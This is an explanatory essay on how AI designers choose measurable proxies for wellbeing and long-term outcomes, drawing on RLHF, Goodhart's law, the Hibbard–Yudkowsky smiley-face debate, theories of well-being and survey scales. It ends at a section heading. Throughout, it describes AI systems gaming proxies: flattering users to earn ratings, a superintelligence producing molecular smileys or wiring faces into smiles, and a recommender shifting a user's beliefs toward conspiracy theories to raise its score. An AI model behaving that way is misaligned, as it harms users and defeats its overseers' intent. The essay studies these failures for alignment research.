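# Choosing Measurable Stand-ins for Values About Inner States and Long-Term Outcomes

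## Values that cannot be observed when an action is scored

In the design of AI systems, a proxy is an observable quantity that people score in place of something they care about but cannot observe. Designers need proxies because they train and select systems by scoring actions, often within seconds, while much of what people want from a system concerns how someone feels, what they understand or how their life turns out. The choice of proxy therefore determines much of what the system learns to do.

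Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she should be the one to apologise. The chatbot replies that her anger is understandable and that her sister should apologise first, and the woman taps the thumbs-up. The company that runs the chatbot wants the advice to make her life better, but when it scores the reply, it has only the thumbs-up to go on.

### Hidden states and late results

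Part of what matters here is in the woman's mind. The reply may have helped her see the quarrel more clearly, or it may only have soothed her. Other people can only infer inner states such as pleasure, understanding and sincere consent from what she says and does. She knows her own mind better than anyone else does, but she can still mistake relief for insight. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by the Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), cites work in which reliance on AI gave people a false sense of competence, and other work in which people's self-image drifted towards a chatbot's personality without their noticing.

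The remaining values concern long-term outcomes, which are results that arrive after the decision they should have informed. In two years, the whole family will be able to see whether the sisters are on speaking terms, without having to know what either of them is thinking, but the company scores the reply today.

Waiting helps with a late result but does little for a hidden state, since the woman's understanding of the quarrel will be as private in two years as it is now. Better questions may reveal more of what she understands today, but not later results that she does not yet know.

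Many of the things people value most depend on both inner states and long-term outcomes. A good education depends on what the student understands, which an exam measures only indirectly, and on what the student can do with that understanding at forty. A lasting friendship requires affection on both sides and has to continue for years. The sisters' case also involves both. If they make peace but each privately goes on resenting the other, the advice has achieved less than it seems.

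### The vocabulary of scoring

The target value is what one wants more of for its own sake, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the example, the target value is the woman's life going better, and the thumbs-up is the proxy. A system's objective is the quantity that its developers train or select it to increase. A proxy need not become an objective, since a company can count thumbs-ups for its own statistics without training on them. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for actions that score well on its objective. A training run that tries millions of replies applies far more of it than someone who picks the better-rated of two drafts.

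Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer, or they rate a single reply. People are too slow to judge every reply in a long training run, so developers train another model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The chatbot then generates replies, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. People give the original judgments at the end of an exchange, before they know what comes of it, so the procedure doesn't register later outcomes, such as whether a woman who talked to the chatbot ever called her sister.

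Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it as a goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the familiar example of a school that teaches to the test and raises marks without raising understanding. Thumbs-ups for the chatbot may track good advice fairly well as long as nobody is trying to collect them, but a hard search for replies that earn thumbs-ups will find flattery as well as good advice.

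### The dispute over smiling faces

In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed rewarding machines for signs of human happiness instead of giving them rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought that laws are inevitably ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine would look for loopholes, so he wanted to give machines values instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more capable machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

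The column also addresses outcomes that come after an action is scored. Hibbard pointed out that investors already used learning machines to predict share prices, so machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as their values. He warned against reducing everything to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died.

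Five years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as his example of a "technical failure" in a draft chapter on AI and global risk. He meant code that runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. A later critical essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, quotes this definition. In Yudkowsky's example, a neural network that has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might classify a tiny picture of a smiley with human smiles. A superintelligence rewarded by such a network could fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

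In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognize human expressions better than any person can and will not mistake molecular smiley faces for human ones. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) argues that Yudkowsky's scenario is contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

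Yudkowsky (2006) replied to the email a day later, arguing that the machine never gets the correction it needs. While it is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to mark one as a mistake. Once it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh its makers' frowns.

He also distinguished telling two images apart from classifying them as a particular person would, most fully in *Magical Categories*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The first is trivial, because a program need only compare the pixels. The second is much harder, because any set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of categories. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. A few thousand labels still leave an enormous number of these divisions possible.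 Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and it may not be the one its makers had in mind.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story he could not trace to a source and offered as a parable. Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. It sorts 100 new photographs correctly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

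In a message of 15 June 2006, Hibbard withdrew the idea of fixed, built-in recognition in favour of a design he had published in 2004, in which the machine keeps learning who is human and what their happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward for that learning. He kept the rest of his proposal, including long-term human happiness as the value the machine should serve. He argued that people must broadly agree on what counts as a human being, because otherwise they could not understand one another, and that a machine rewarded for matching this consensus will learn it. As safeguards, he proposed that the machine count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people, and that it give unhappiness more weight than happiness.

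Hibbard's position on recognition looks stronger now that a chatbot can explain why a smiley is not a happy person. Heylighen goes further and argues that language models absorb human values, along with knowledge, from the text they learn from. But *Magical Categories* also makes an argument that holds even if recognition is perfect. If a sufficiently powerful machine were rewarded for human smiles, and its concept of a smile covered every human smile and nothing else, it would do best by wiring human faces into permanent smiles. Rewarding it for human agreement has the same problem, since the machine would gain by producing expressions of agreement by any means.

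Hibbard could fairly answer that he wanted happiness, that smiles were only evidence of it, and that a machine with good models of people would recognize that the wired faces belong to miserable people. But whether the machine acts on that information depends on whether its objective scores smiles or happiness, and nobody can observe happiness. The same problem arises without a superintelligence. A system that counts thumbs-up taps accurately has misclassified nothing when the woman rewards a reply that flattered her.

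To score happiness itself, someone would have to convey what it is. Arbital's *Complexity of value* imagines a person trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after still more, a human in a simulated world. When the person starts to explain that the relationships have to be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one. Each answer depends on something the earlier answers did not contain. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise concludes that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that machines should learn them statistically. The worry about labels remains, because a machine can learn from examples only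 the distinctions that appear in them.

### From watch time to conversations

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) included this problem in a research agenda for machine learning, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They wrote that happiness, good judgment, meaningful experiences and autonomy are hard to define and measure, while clicks and watch time are easy to count, and that systems optimise what is measurable. In their account, some platforms maximised click-through rates as a proxy for enjoyment, which unintentionally addicted many users and lowered their well-being.

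Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that long-term outcomes are hard to optimise for because short-term and long-term well-being are often anticorrelated. They cited the hedonistic paradox, the observation that people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it. A system that improves by small steps, keeping whatever scores better at the moment, may then settle on impulsive pleasures and stay there. The designer can avoid this by optimising over long periods, but then each test takes too long for her to find and correct failures quickly. "Often anticorrelated" is a strong claim for a research agenda that reports no measurements of its own. The argument needs only the weaker claim that short-term and long-term well-being conflict in enough cases for a search to find some of them.

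Denton and colleagues described the same problem in chatbots as alignment myopia, a focus on what users prefer at the moment with too little attention to what follows. They argue that RLHF relies on real-time judgments of single replies, so the reward misses effects that build up over weeks of use. Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model against written principles, depends less on ratings but also generally grades replies one at a time. The table summarizes their comparison of what users get immediately with what may come later.

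| Part of well-being | What a user can reward at once | What may build up with long use |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work, help with a missing skill | Weaker critical thinking and recall; skills never acquired |
| Relationships | Advice, company, relief from loneliness | Less skill in dealing with people, less patience with them, withdrawal |
| Feelings | Comfort at any hour | Dependence; less tolerance for real-world conflict |
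| Identity and agency | Room to explore and confide; confidence | Less trust in oneself; reinforced delusions; work that no longer feels like one's own |

The woman's quarrel belongs in the relationships category. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that flattering replies can make people feel less responsible for their part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. If that happened to her, the reply would still be scored as a success because of the thumbs-up.

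The evidence for the table is uneven and comes from other researchers' work, as Denton and colleagues ran no experiment. Some entries rest on observation over time, such as a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, which found early productivity gains and a gradual erosion of expertise. Others are closer to conjecture. Some effects can also be beneficial as well as harmful. For example, companion chatbots can lessen chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. Denton and colleagues do not claim that training on short-term ratings is the only cause of the harms they list, and the studies they gather do not separate its contribution from that of other causes.

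The obvious response is to measure outcomes over a longer period, and the makers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show, have already tried this. Platforms that had optimised for clicks, views and likes turned to "long-term value", which, as Denton and colleagues recount, they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. Retention partly captures the long-term outcome but doesn't reveal the user's inner state. If the woman consults the chatbot every evening for a year, the usage log looks the same whether she is flourishing or dependent on it.

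Tracking her properly would take diaries or repeated surveys, which are hard to run for millions of users. If the sisters make up, the chatbot's reply will be one influence among many, and it will be hard to tell how much it contributed. Findings from such studies also generally arrive after developers have built the model, so they rarely shape its training.

Even with perfect measurement, the company would still have to decide what to do when the woman wants reassurance but would be better off with an awkward question. Denton and colleagues ask developers to make explicit whose welfare a system serves, over what period, by which values, and who bears the burdens. They do not want developers to give up immediate usefulness or replace users' preferences with one fixed conception of welfare. Standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, so a developer who overrides the woman's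 preference for her own good needs some account of what her good is.

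## Deciding what the value is before choosing a measure

A designer who gives the woman the reassurance she wants has also made a judgment about what is good for her, perhaps without noticing. Decision analysis, the discipline that helps people structure choices with several aims, has a procedure for working out what they are trying to achieve before they pick a measure.

### From means to ends

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out the procedure in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). He thought people should identify what they value before they collect options, because options matter only as means to something people value. People usually collect the available options first and then look for the best one. *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, his article for MIT Sloan Management Review, defines values as principles for evaluating how desirable any option or consequence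 is.

People who use the procedure first list everything they want from the decision, in any order, and then ask why each item is important. If the answer is a further aim, the item is a means objective, and they ask the same question about the further aim. They have reached a fundamental objective when they can only answer that it is what they care about. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) adds three companion questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. Asking how an aim can be achieved leads back to means. Asking what someone means by a vague aim splits it into parts, and asking which more general aim a part belongs to regroups them.

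Suppose the team behind the advice chatbot lists its goals as high ratings, returning users, a warm tone, relief for the user, a better understanding of the quarrel, peace with the sister and subscription income. Ratings and a warm tone are means. Ratings matter because good advice tends to earn them, and a warm tone matters because an upset person stops reading a cold reply. Income is an end for the company but not part of the woman's good, so the team should list it separately. Understanding the quarrel is harder to classify. One team member says it matters because it helps the woman make peace. Another says that seeing her own part in the quarrel is worth something even if her sister never calls.

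The final evaluation should leave out means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Asset Management* gives the example of a pipeline, where preventing accidents matters because accidents kill people, damage the environment and interrupt the flow of oil. An operator who scored accidents alongside deaths and damage would count the same harm twice. The chatbot team would make the same mistake if it added thumbs-ups to a measure of relief, assuming that people tap the button because they feel relieved. The team can still use thumbs-ups as a proxy, knowing that it is scoring a means.

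Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report from their earlier work (2008) that people listing their objectives unaided often miss up to half of those they later acknowledge to be important, even in decisions with large personal consequences. If a user is asked what she wants from an advice chatbot, she may not mention wanting to handle the next quarrel without it, though she might agree at once if someone suggested it. It therefore makes sense to show people a list that others have compiled as well as asking them for their own.

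Keeney's question also leaves open when to stop asking it. According to a chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision frame is a means in another. For a team that designs the chatbot's tone, making a user feel heard may be the final goal. Once the decision concerns the woman's life as a whole, the two team members who disagreed about understanding cannot settle their dispute by asking "why?" again, because they have different theories of well-being.

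### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers commonly follow Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. If you keep asking them why something matters, their final answer is always how it feels to someone. A hedonist could want the woman to understand the quarrel, but only because happier years might follow.

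Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This depends on whether the world matches her desire, not on what she believes. If she wants her sister's forgiveness and her sister only pretends to forgive her, her desire is unfulfilled, even if she never finds out. People also want things out of ignorance or panic, so many desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly.

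On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life. The second team member, who valued understanding for itself, took a similar view.

| Theory | What a designer would try to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How the woman feels, sampled over months | She may feel good because she believes something false |
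| Desire theory | Whether her considered aims come true | Someone has to work out what she would want if she were informed |
| Objective list | Her understanding, her friendships, her ability to decide for herself | Someone has to justify the list to people who reject it |

A single thumbs-up is a poor measure on all three theories. It records one moment of feeling, does not show whether the sister forgave anyone, and gives very little information about friendship or understanding. The theories also agree in many ordinary cases. A real reconciliation, for example, would be pleasant, give the woman what she wants, and restore a friendship. A designer needs to choose between the theories when they disagree, as they do if the chatbot keeps her contented with a flattering but false picture of her family.

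### Would people choose a pleasant illusion?

Robert Nozick gave the best-known case of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, neuropsychologists can float a person in a tank with electrodes in her brain and give her any experiences she likes, so that she believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not only experience doing them. If pleasure were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to refuse a machine that supplied more of it. He concluded that something besides experience matters to people.

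The argument assumes that people refuse the machine because they would lose contact with reality. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now stay or leave. 87 per cent chose to stay when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 46 per cent when told nothing about their real life, and 50 per cent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, far more people should have left for Monaco. De Brigard suggested that people favour whatever life they already have.

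Dan Weijers took this further in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). In his version of the original scenario, 84 per cent refused to connect, but some of their reasons had nothing to do with valuing reality, such as a fear that the machine would break down. When he asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent time both inside and outside a machine, so that neither life was the familiar one, they split almost evenly.

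These results weaken the argument that hedonism is false because people refuse, since much of the refusal comes from attachment to the familiar, but they do not show that hedonism is true. With no information about what awaited them, 54 per cent of De Brigard's students gave up a life they were told to imagine as their own. A hedonist can answer that those students chose badly, because a survey of choices shows what people want, not necessarily what is good for them. A designer who accepts that answer would score the chatbot by a standard that many of its users reject.

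Desire theories explain the machine case well, because the person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one. They have more trouble with people who have learned to want very little. Amartya Sen argued in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that people in lasting deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent described their health as ill or indifferent, against 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows in that society were a particularly deprived group. Sen proposed looking at what a person is actually able to do and to be, which he called capabilities.

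Philosophers call a want that has shrunk to fit what seems possible an adaptive preference. Such a want would mislead both a designer who measures moods and one who counts satisfied wants. A man who has given up on having friends and talks to a chatbot every night might report that he feels fine and is getting what he wants. An objective list of goods that includes friendship would show his loss, but it would also score a contented hermit as deprived. To tell the two men apart, a designer would need to know how each came to want what he wants and what else was open to him.

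### The pointers problem

The argument so far has assumed that when people say what they value, the thing they name exists and can be measured. John Wentworth questioned this in *The Pointers Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He simplified a person to an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected value.

The woman hears her sister's voice on the telephone and reads her messages, and from these she infers that her sister is hurt or has forgiven her. Statisticians call quantities inferred this way latent variables. Almost everything people care about is latent in this sense, even ordinary objects such as trees, which people infer from patterns of light.

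Her values depend on these latent variables. Let X be the latent variables in her model, and let u(X) be how good each combination of them is. She acts to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of u given what she knows, but this is only her estimate. She wants her sister to have forgiven her, whether or not she ever learns of it, and doesn't value a high estimate for its own sake.

X is part of her model of the world and may not correspond to anything real. She may picture forgiveness as a single thing that her sister has either granted or withheld, while her sister may feel warmly towards her on most days, get irritated at Christmas and avoid one memory. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants real ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist.

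A machine that tries to serve her will therefore repeat her mistakes if it uses her model of the world, but if it uses a better model, the things she values may not appear in it. Wentworth's problem is to find which things in the world, if any, the variables in her model refer to.

An AI may not learn what people value by asking them to rank options. If it shows them pictures of possible worlds, they may rank a world low when its pictures include mass graves, but not when the pictures leave out the killing. The AI may then conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those, but people cannot predict the consequences well enough, and some actions may involve things outside their understanding of the world. Watching behaviour has limits too. Someone can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of her choices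 will ever affect, so her choices don't show how much she cares.

Wentworth granted that many concepts do match something in the world. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model of the world could learn to recognise it. A commenter on the post added that people have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and that an AI should learn how they would want such cases handled, on reflection, instead of having a solution imposed from outside. The woman could probably say what she would care about if forgiveness turned out to be a mixture of moods. A designer can ask users that question before writing a survey item about forgiveness. Whether the item then measures what its name suggests is a separate question about the validity of survey scales.

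### Whose verdict counts when the system changes the person

The woman's values can also change while she uses the chatbot. After a year of evening conversations, she may have stopped caring about her sister and be glad of it, though this would have appalled her when she first asked for advice. If the designer's target is what she wants, the answer depends on whether the designer uses her values from before or after the change.

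L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why neither has obvious authority. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a child. Beforehand, a person cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, so she cannot weigh it properly. Afterwards she can, but with preferences that the experience produced. Testimony from happy parents has the same weakness. Paul suggested that people choose such experiences partly to discover who they will become. This suits someone who knows she is making a momentous choice, but the woman only asked who should apologise.

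*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem mathematically. In standard reinforcement learning, a system moves between states by taking actions, and a single reward function scores each step. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change the person's θ. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every θ the person could reach.

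In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Once they have influenced him, he scores it at +100. The natural Bob wants the system never to show them to him, even if he later becomes a believer, while the believing Bob wants it always to show them.

Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's reward function at that moment. The first step of influence lowers the total score by 100 points, the second brings it back to zero, and from the third onward it is positive. If the horizon is longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.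 The table shows what happens under other objectives.

| Whose verdict scores the steps | What the system does with Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Influences him if the horizon exceeds two steps | He pays for the change only once |
| Bob at the end | Influences him even with a one-step horizon | The earlier Bob's objection counts for nothing |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state | If he starts as a believer, it keeps him one |
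| Every possible Bob, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Does nothing | It may also rule out useful help |

According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF is closest to scoring by the final self, because people judge a reply after reading it. The woman gives her thumbs-up after the reply has already influenced her. Favouring her initial self would protect her from that influence, but it has its own problems. In another example, adapted from Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into a poet's life and keeps him there even after he comes to hate it.

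A designer could also reject both selves' standards and score every step by one reward function she considers correct. This avoids choosing between the earlier and later person, but she again needs a theory of well-being to defend her standard. She cannot derive that theory from the mathematics because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers with a different story can make the influence look desirable. If the system were a therapy program and the believing Bob were a man who had recovered from a phobia, most people would side with the later self.

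Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and all of them either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use. They remain hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A good friend who advises the woman will also change her a little, but the friend has not tried thousands of ways of talking to her and kept the ones she liked best afterwards.

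### The case against preferences as the standard

Each reward function in that model represents preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the use of preferences as the standard more broadly. It describes a "preferentist" approach, which treats human behaviour as roughly maximising a utility function and an aligned system as one that satisfies the preferences this function represents. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) also observes that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values.

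In the usual model, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where U is her utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose the soothing reply is worth one unit more to the woman than the awkward one. She picks it about 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and about 95 per cent if β is 3. The developer sees only her choices and infers U from them.

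One problem is that the choices do not determine U. If β and every utility change sign, the probabilities stay the same, so a woman who reliably picks what is good for her would produce the same data as a woman who reliably picks what is bad for her. The data alone cannot exclude the second possibility, though nobody believes it about people in general. Milder versions, in which people err systematically in certain moods, are quite believable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and to give more weight to choices that follow longer thought.

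Another problem with a single scale is that it requires every pair of options to be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. A utility function assigns each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a similar objection to the paired comparisons that developers collect for RLHF. One person's judgments may come from several core values that conflict irreducibly in hard trade-offs.

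Their deepest objection is that a preference only ranks one reply above another and leaves out the reasons. Those reasons lie in what they call thick concepts, such as honesty, helpfulness and health, which describe a thing and evaluate it at once. Suppose the woman prefers the soothing reply because it was kind. A system that learns only that she preferred it cannot predict whether she would want soothing words about a lump in her breast. It would have a better chance of getting this new case right if it learned what she means by kindness.

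Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then acts on the ranking, which may be incomplete. They propose aligning a system with the standards of its social role, which everyone with a stake in it would negotiate. An adviser on family quarrels would then have to meet a standard of good advice, which might include considering the absent sister's side fairly.

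A strong point in favour of using preferences is that it leaves the final decision with the person whose life it is. A company can use a standard of good advice to overrule her, a worry that comes up again under paternalism in the design of objectives. A defender of preferences can also appeal to what she would prefer if she were well informed and thinking clearly. This deals with some of her mistakes, but a designer still has to decide what would meet those conditions in a quarrel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that a list of comparisons alone would give little guidance in new situations.

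### Ruth Chang's case for working from values

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang also rejects preferences as the standard, and she objects to proxies as such. In a February 2025 talk, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued that AI design rests on two mistakes about value.

The first assumption, which Chang calls "values proxy", is that designers can achieve an evaluative end, such as hiring the best candidate, by pursuing something non-evaluative across a wide range of circumstances. A hiring program may look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, and so mark down good applicants who differ from them. Chang argues that a better proxy would not fix this, because what makes someone a good hire varies with the circumstances, and no fixed non-evaluative quantity varies in the same way. She wants small systems that mostly process evaluative facts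 rather than proxies for them, each confined to a single kind of evaluative problem.

The second mistake is to assume that of any two options, one must be better or else they are equally good. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in law and philosophy and finds neither better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, and often it does not. Chang says that such options are on a par. She argues that people resolve these hard choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them new reasons to favour it. She thinks a machine cannot make that commitment for them, so it should recognise hard choices and leave them to the person. In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compared a system that always picks for its user to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. Their choices may be reasonable, but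 the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

Whether the woman should be the one to apologise could well be a hard choice in this sense. On Chang's view, the chatbot should lay out the reasons for each option and let her decide. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) accepts that AI agents need to deal with hard choices, but it counts more cases as hard than Chang does and denies that picking arbitrarily in such cases is always wrong. If that is right, the chatbot could sometimes just suggest an option, for example when a user asks what to have for dinner.

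### What a designer must still observe

Even if developers take Chang's advice and build the chatbot around wise counsel itself, the system still needs evidence of which replies are wise and which are flattery. Developers could ask trained counsellors to read transcripts, ask the woman a year later, or use the many texts in which people call advice wise or foolish. Each source records somebody's judgment. Counsellors get tired, see only one side of the quarrel, and can mistake a smooth reply for a wise one. Training the system on their verdicts will reward whatever impresses them. Wentworth conceded the general point when he wrote that designers and their systems see a person's behaviour and perhaps her physical workings, but never the model in her head.

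This reply rules out doing without proxies altogether, but much of Chang's argument still holds because some proxies adapt to circumstances better than others. A counsellor judging whether a response was kind can notice that disagreeing was the kind thing to do in that case, which a count of return visits can't capture. So it is reasonable to expect evaluative judgments to remain reliable across a wider range of cases than counts of behaviour. How much wider is an empirical question, and the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's own project to build such systems as a one-year effort with deliberately simplified models.

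The same goes for the critique of preferences. Someone still has to judge whether a reply meets the standard of a good adviser, but the designer asks them a different question. The woman may just report her relief if she is asked "Which reply do you prefer?", but she has to apply the concept of fairness to answer "Which reply was fairer to your sister?" She may still answer wrongly or out of spite, but the designer has some idea of what a wrong answer would be and could also ask the sister.

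## Asking people how they feel and how their lives are going

The company could also ask the woman who wanted advice how she feels or how her life is going, instead of counting her thumbs-ups. Social scientists have asked very large numbers of people these questions, and they have argued for decades about what the answers mean.

### Satisfaction, momentary feeling and meaning

Life-evaluation questions ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. A common wording is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Cantril's ladder instead asks people which rung they are on, with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* points out that people who answer such questions judge their lives by their own criteria. This makes life evaluation a natural measure for desire theories of well-being. If the woman cares more about her sister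 than about her salary, she can give her sister more weight. But she can only judge what she knows, so her answer would not reflect that her sister was only pretending to forgive her.

A hedonist would rather know how someone feels from hour to hour. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments over several days to report what they are feeling and usually what they are doing. Researchers ask in the moment because people misremember how they felt. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993) had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers endured the same 60 seconds and then 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one, which contained more pain but ended less badly. A user who rates a conversation just after its soothing last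 sentence could make a similar mistake.

Experience sampling largely avoids this problem, but it interrupts people all week. It also measures only feelings, so it would record a pleasant week for a woman who felt good even though her chatbot had given her a false picture of her family.

The remaining type of question is whether people find the things they do in life worthwhile. Researchers call this component eudaimonia, after Aristotle's word for living well. It can differ from pleasure. When Mathew White and Paul Dolan (2009) asked people about the previous day's activities, time with children scored better on reward than on pleasure. Questions about meaning come closest to objective-list theories, but the answers are still the person's own opinion, so the man who has given up on friends and talks to a chatbot every night may well find it worthwhile.

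The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers all three components in its updated guidelines for national statistical offices. It reports that 89 per cent of its member countries collect life satisfaction in official statistics. Its short core module has questions on life satisfaction, whether one's activities are worthwhile, and pain over the past week. The OECD dropped three questions from the core, on how happy, worried and depressed people felt yesterday, but still recommends them for longer surveys. One reason was that these questions need large samples, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. Likewise, the chatbot's developers might learn whether an update helped from thousands of users' moods on one evening, but they would learn little about one woman from her mood that evening.

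### What an average assumes

Suppose the company tries two versions of the chatbot and asks the users of each how satisfied they are with their lives. Half of version A's users answer 4 and half answer 9, for a mean of 6.5. All of version B's users answer 7. The company concludes that version B is better.

Now suppose that a 9 stands for a satisfaction level of 12, while a 4 and a 7 stand for levels of 4 and 7. Group A's true mean is then (4 + 12)/2 = 8, so group A is better off. Everyone answered honestly and used the scale in the same way, but the company wrongly assumed that the steps between answers are equal.

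The comparison also assumes that a 7 means the same to different people. If people in group A grade more strictly, their 4 might be what others would call a 6. Comparing this year's answers with last year's assumes that each person still means the same thing by a 7. In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, Plant (2024) uses "linearity" for equal steps on the scale and "comparability" for shared meaning, either between people or over time. If both hold, the answers are cardinal, meaning that researchers can add and average them as they do heights. This requires feelings to come in amounts, which Plant takes for granted because people can plainly be more or less happy.

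Unequal steps cannot reverse every comparison. If half of group A had answered 4 and half 6, everyone in A would have answered lower than everyone in group B, and stretching the scale could not put A ahead as long as the answers stayed in order. In the original example, more people in B answer 7 or higher, but more people in A answer 9 or higher, so the result depends on how much the top of the scale counts.

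The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that real data almost always leave room for such a reversal. Researchers often assume that underlying happiness h follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which they estimate from the answers. But the answers give only an order, and e^(ch) puts people in the same order as h for any positive number c, while stretching the top of the scale. The mean of e^(ch) is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2). Since c² multiplies the spread and only c multiplies the mean, a large enough c puts the more varied group ahead. If A has the lower mean and the larger spread, it overtakes B once

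c > 2(μ_B − μ_A) / (σ_A² − σ_B²).

Stretching the bottom of the scale instead lowers the mean of the more varied group relative to the other. Two groups rarely have exactly the same spread, so a suitable transformation can reverse almost any ranking. Bond and Lang reversed well-known findings this way, including the ranking of countries by happiness. They also pointed out that people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are, so even if the steps between answers were equal, the answers would not fully determine a group's mean happiness.

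### How unequal the steps are

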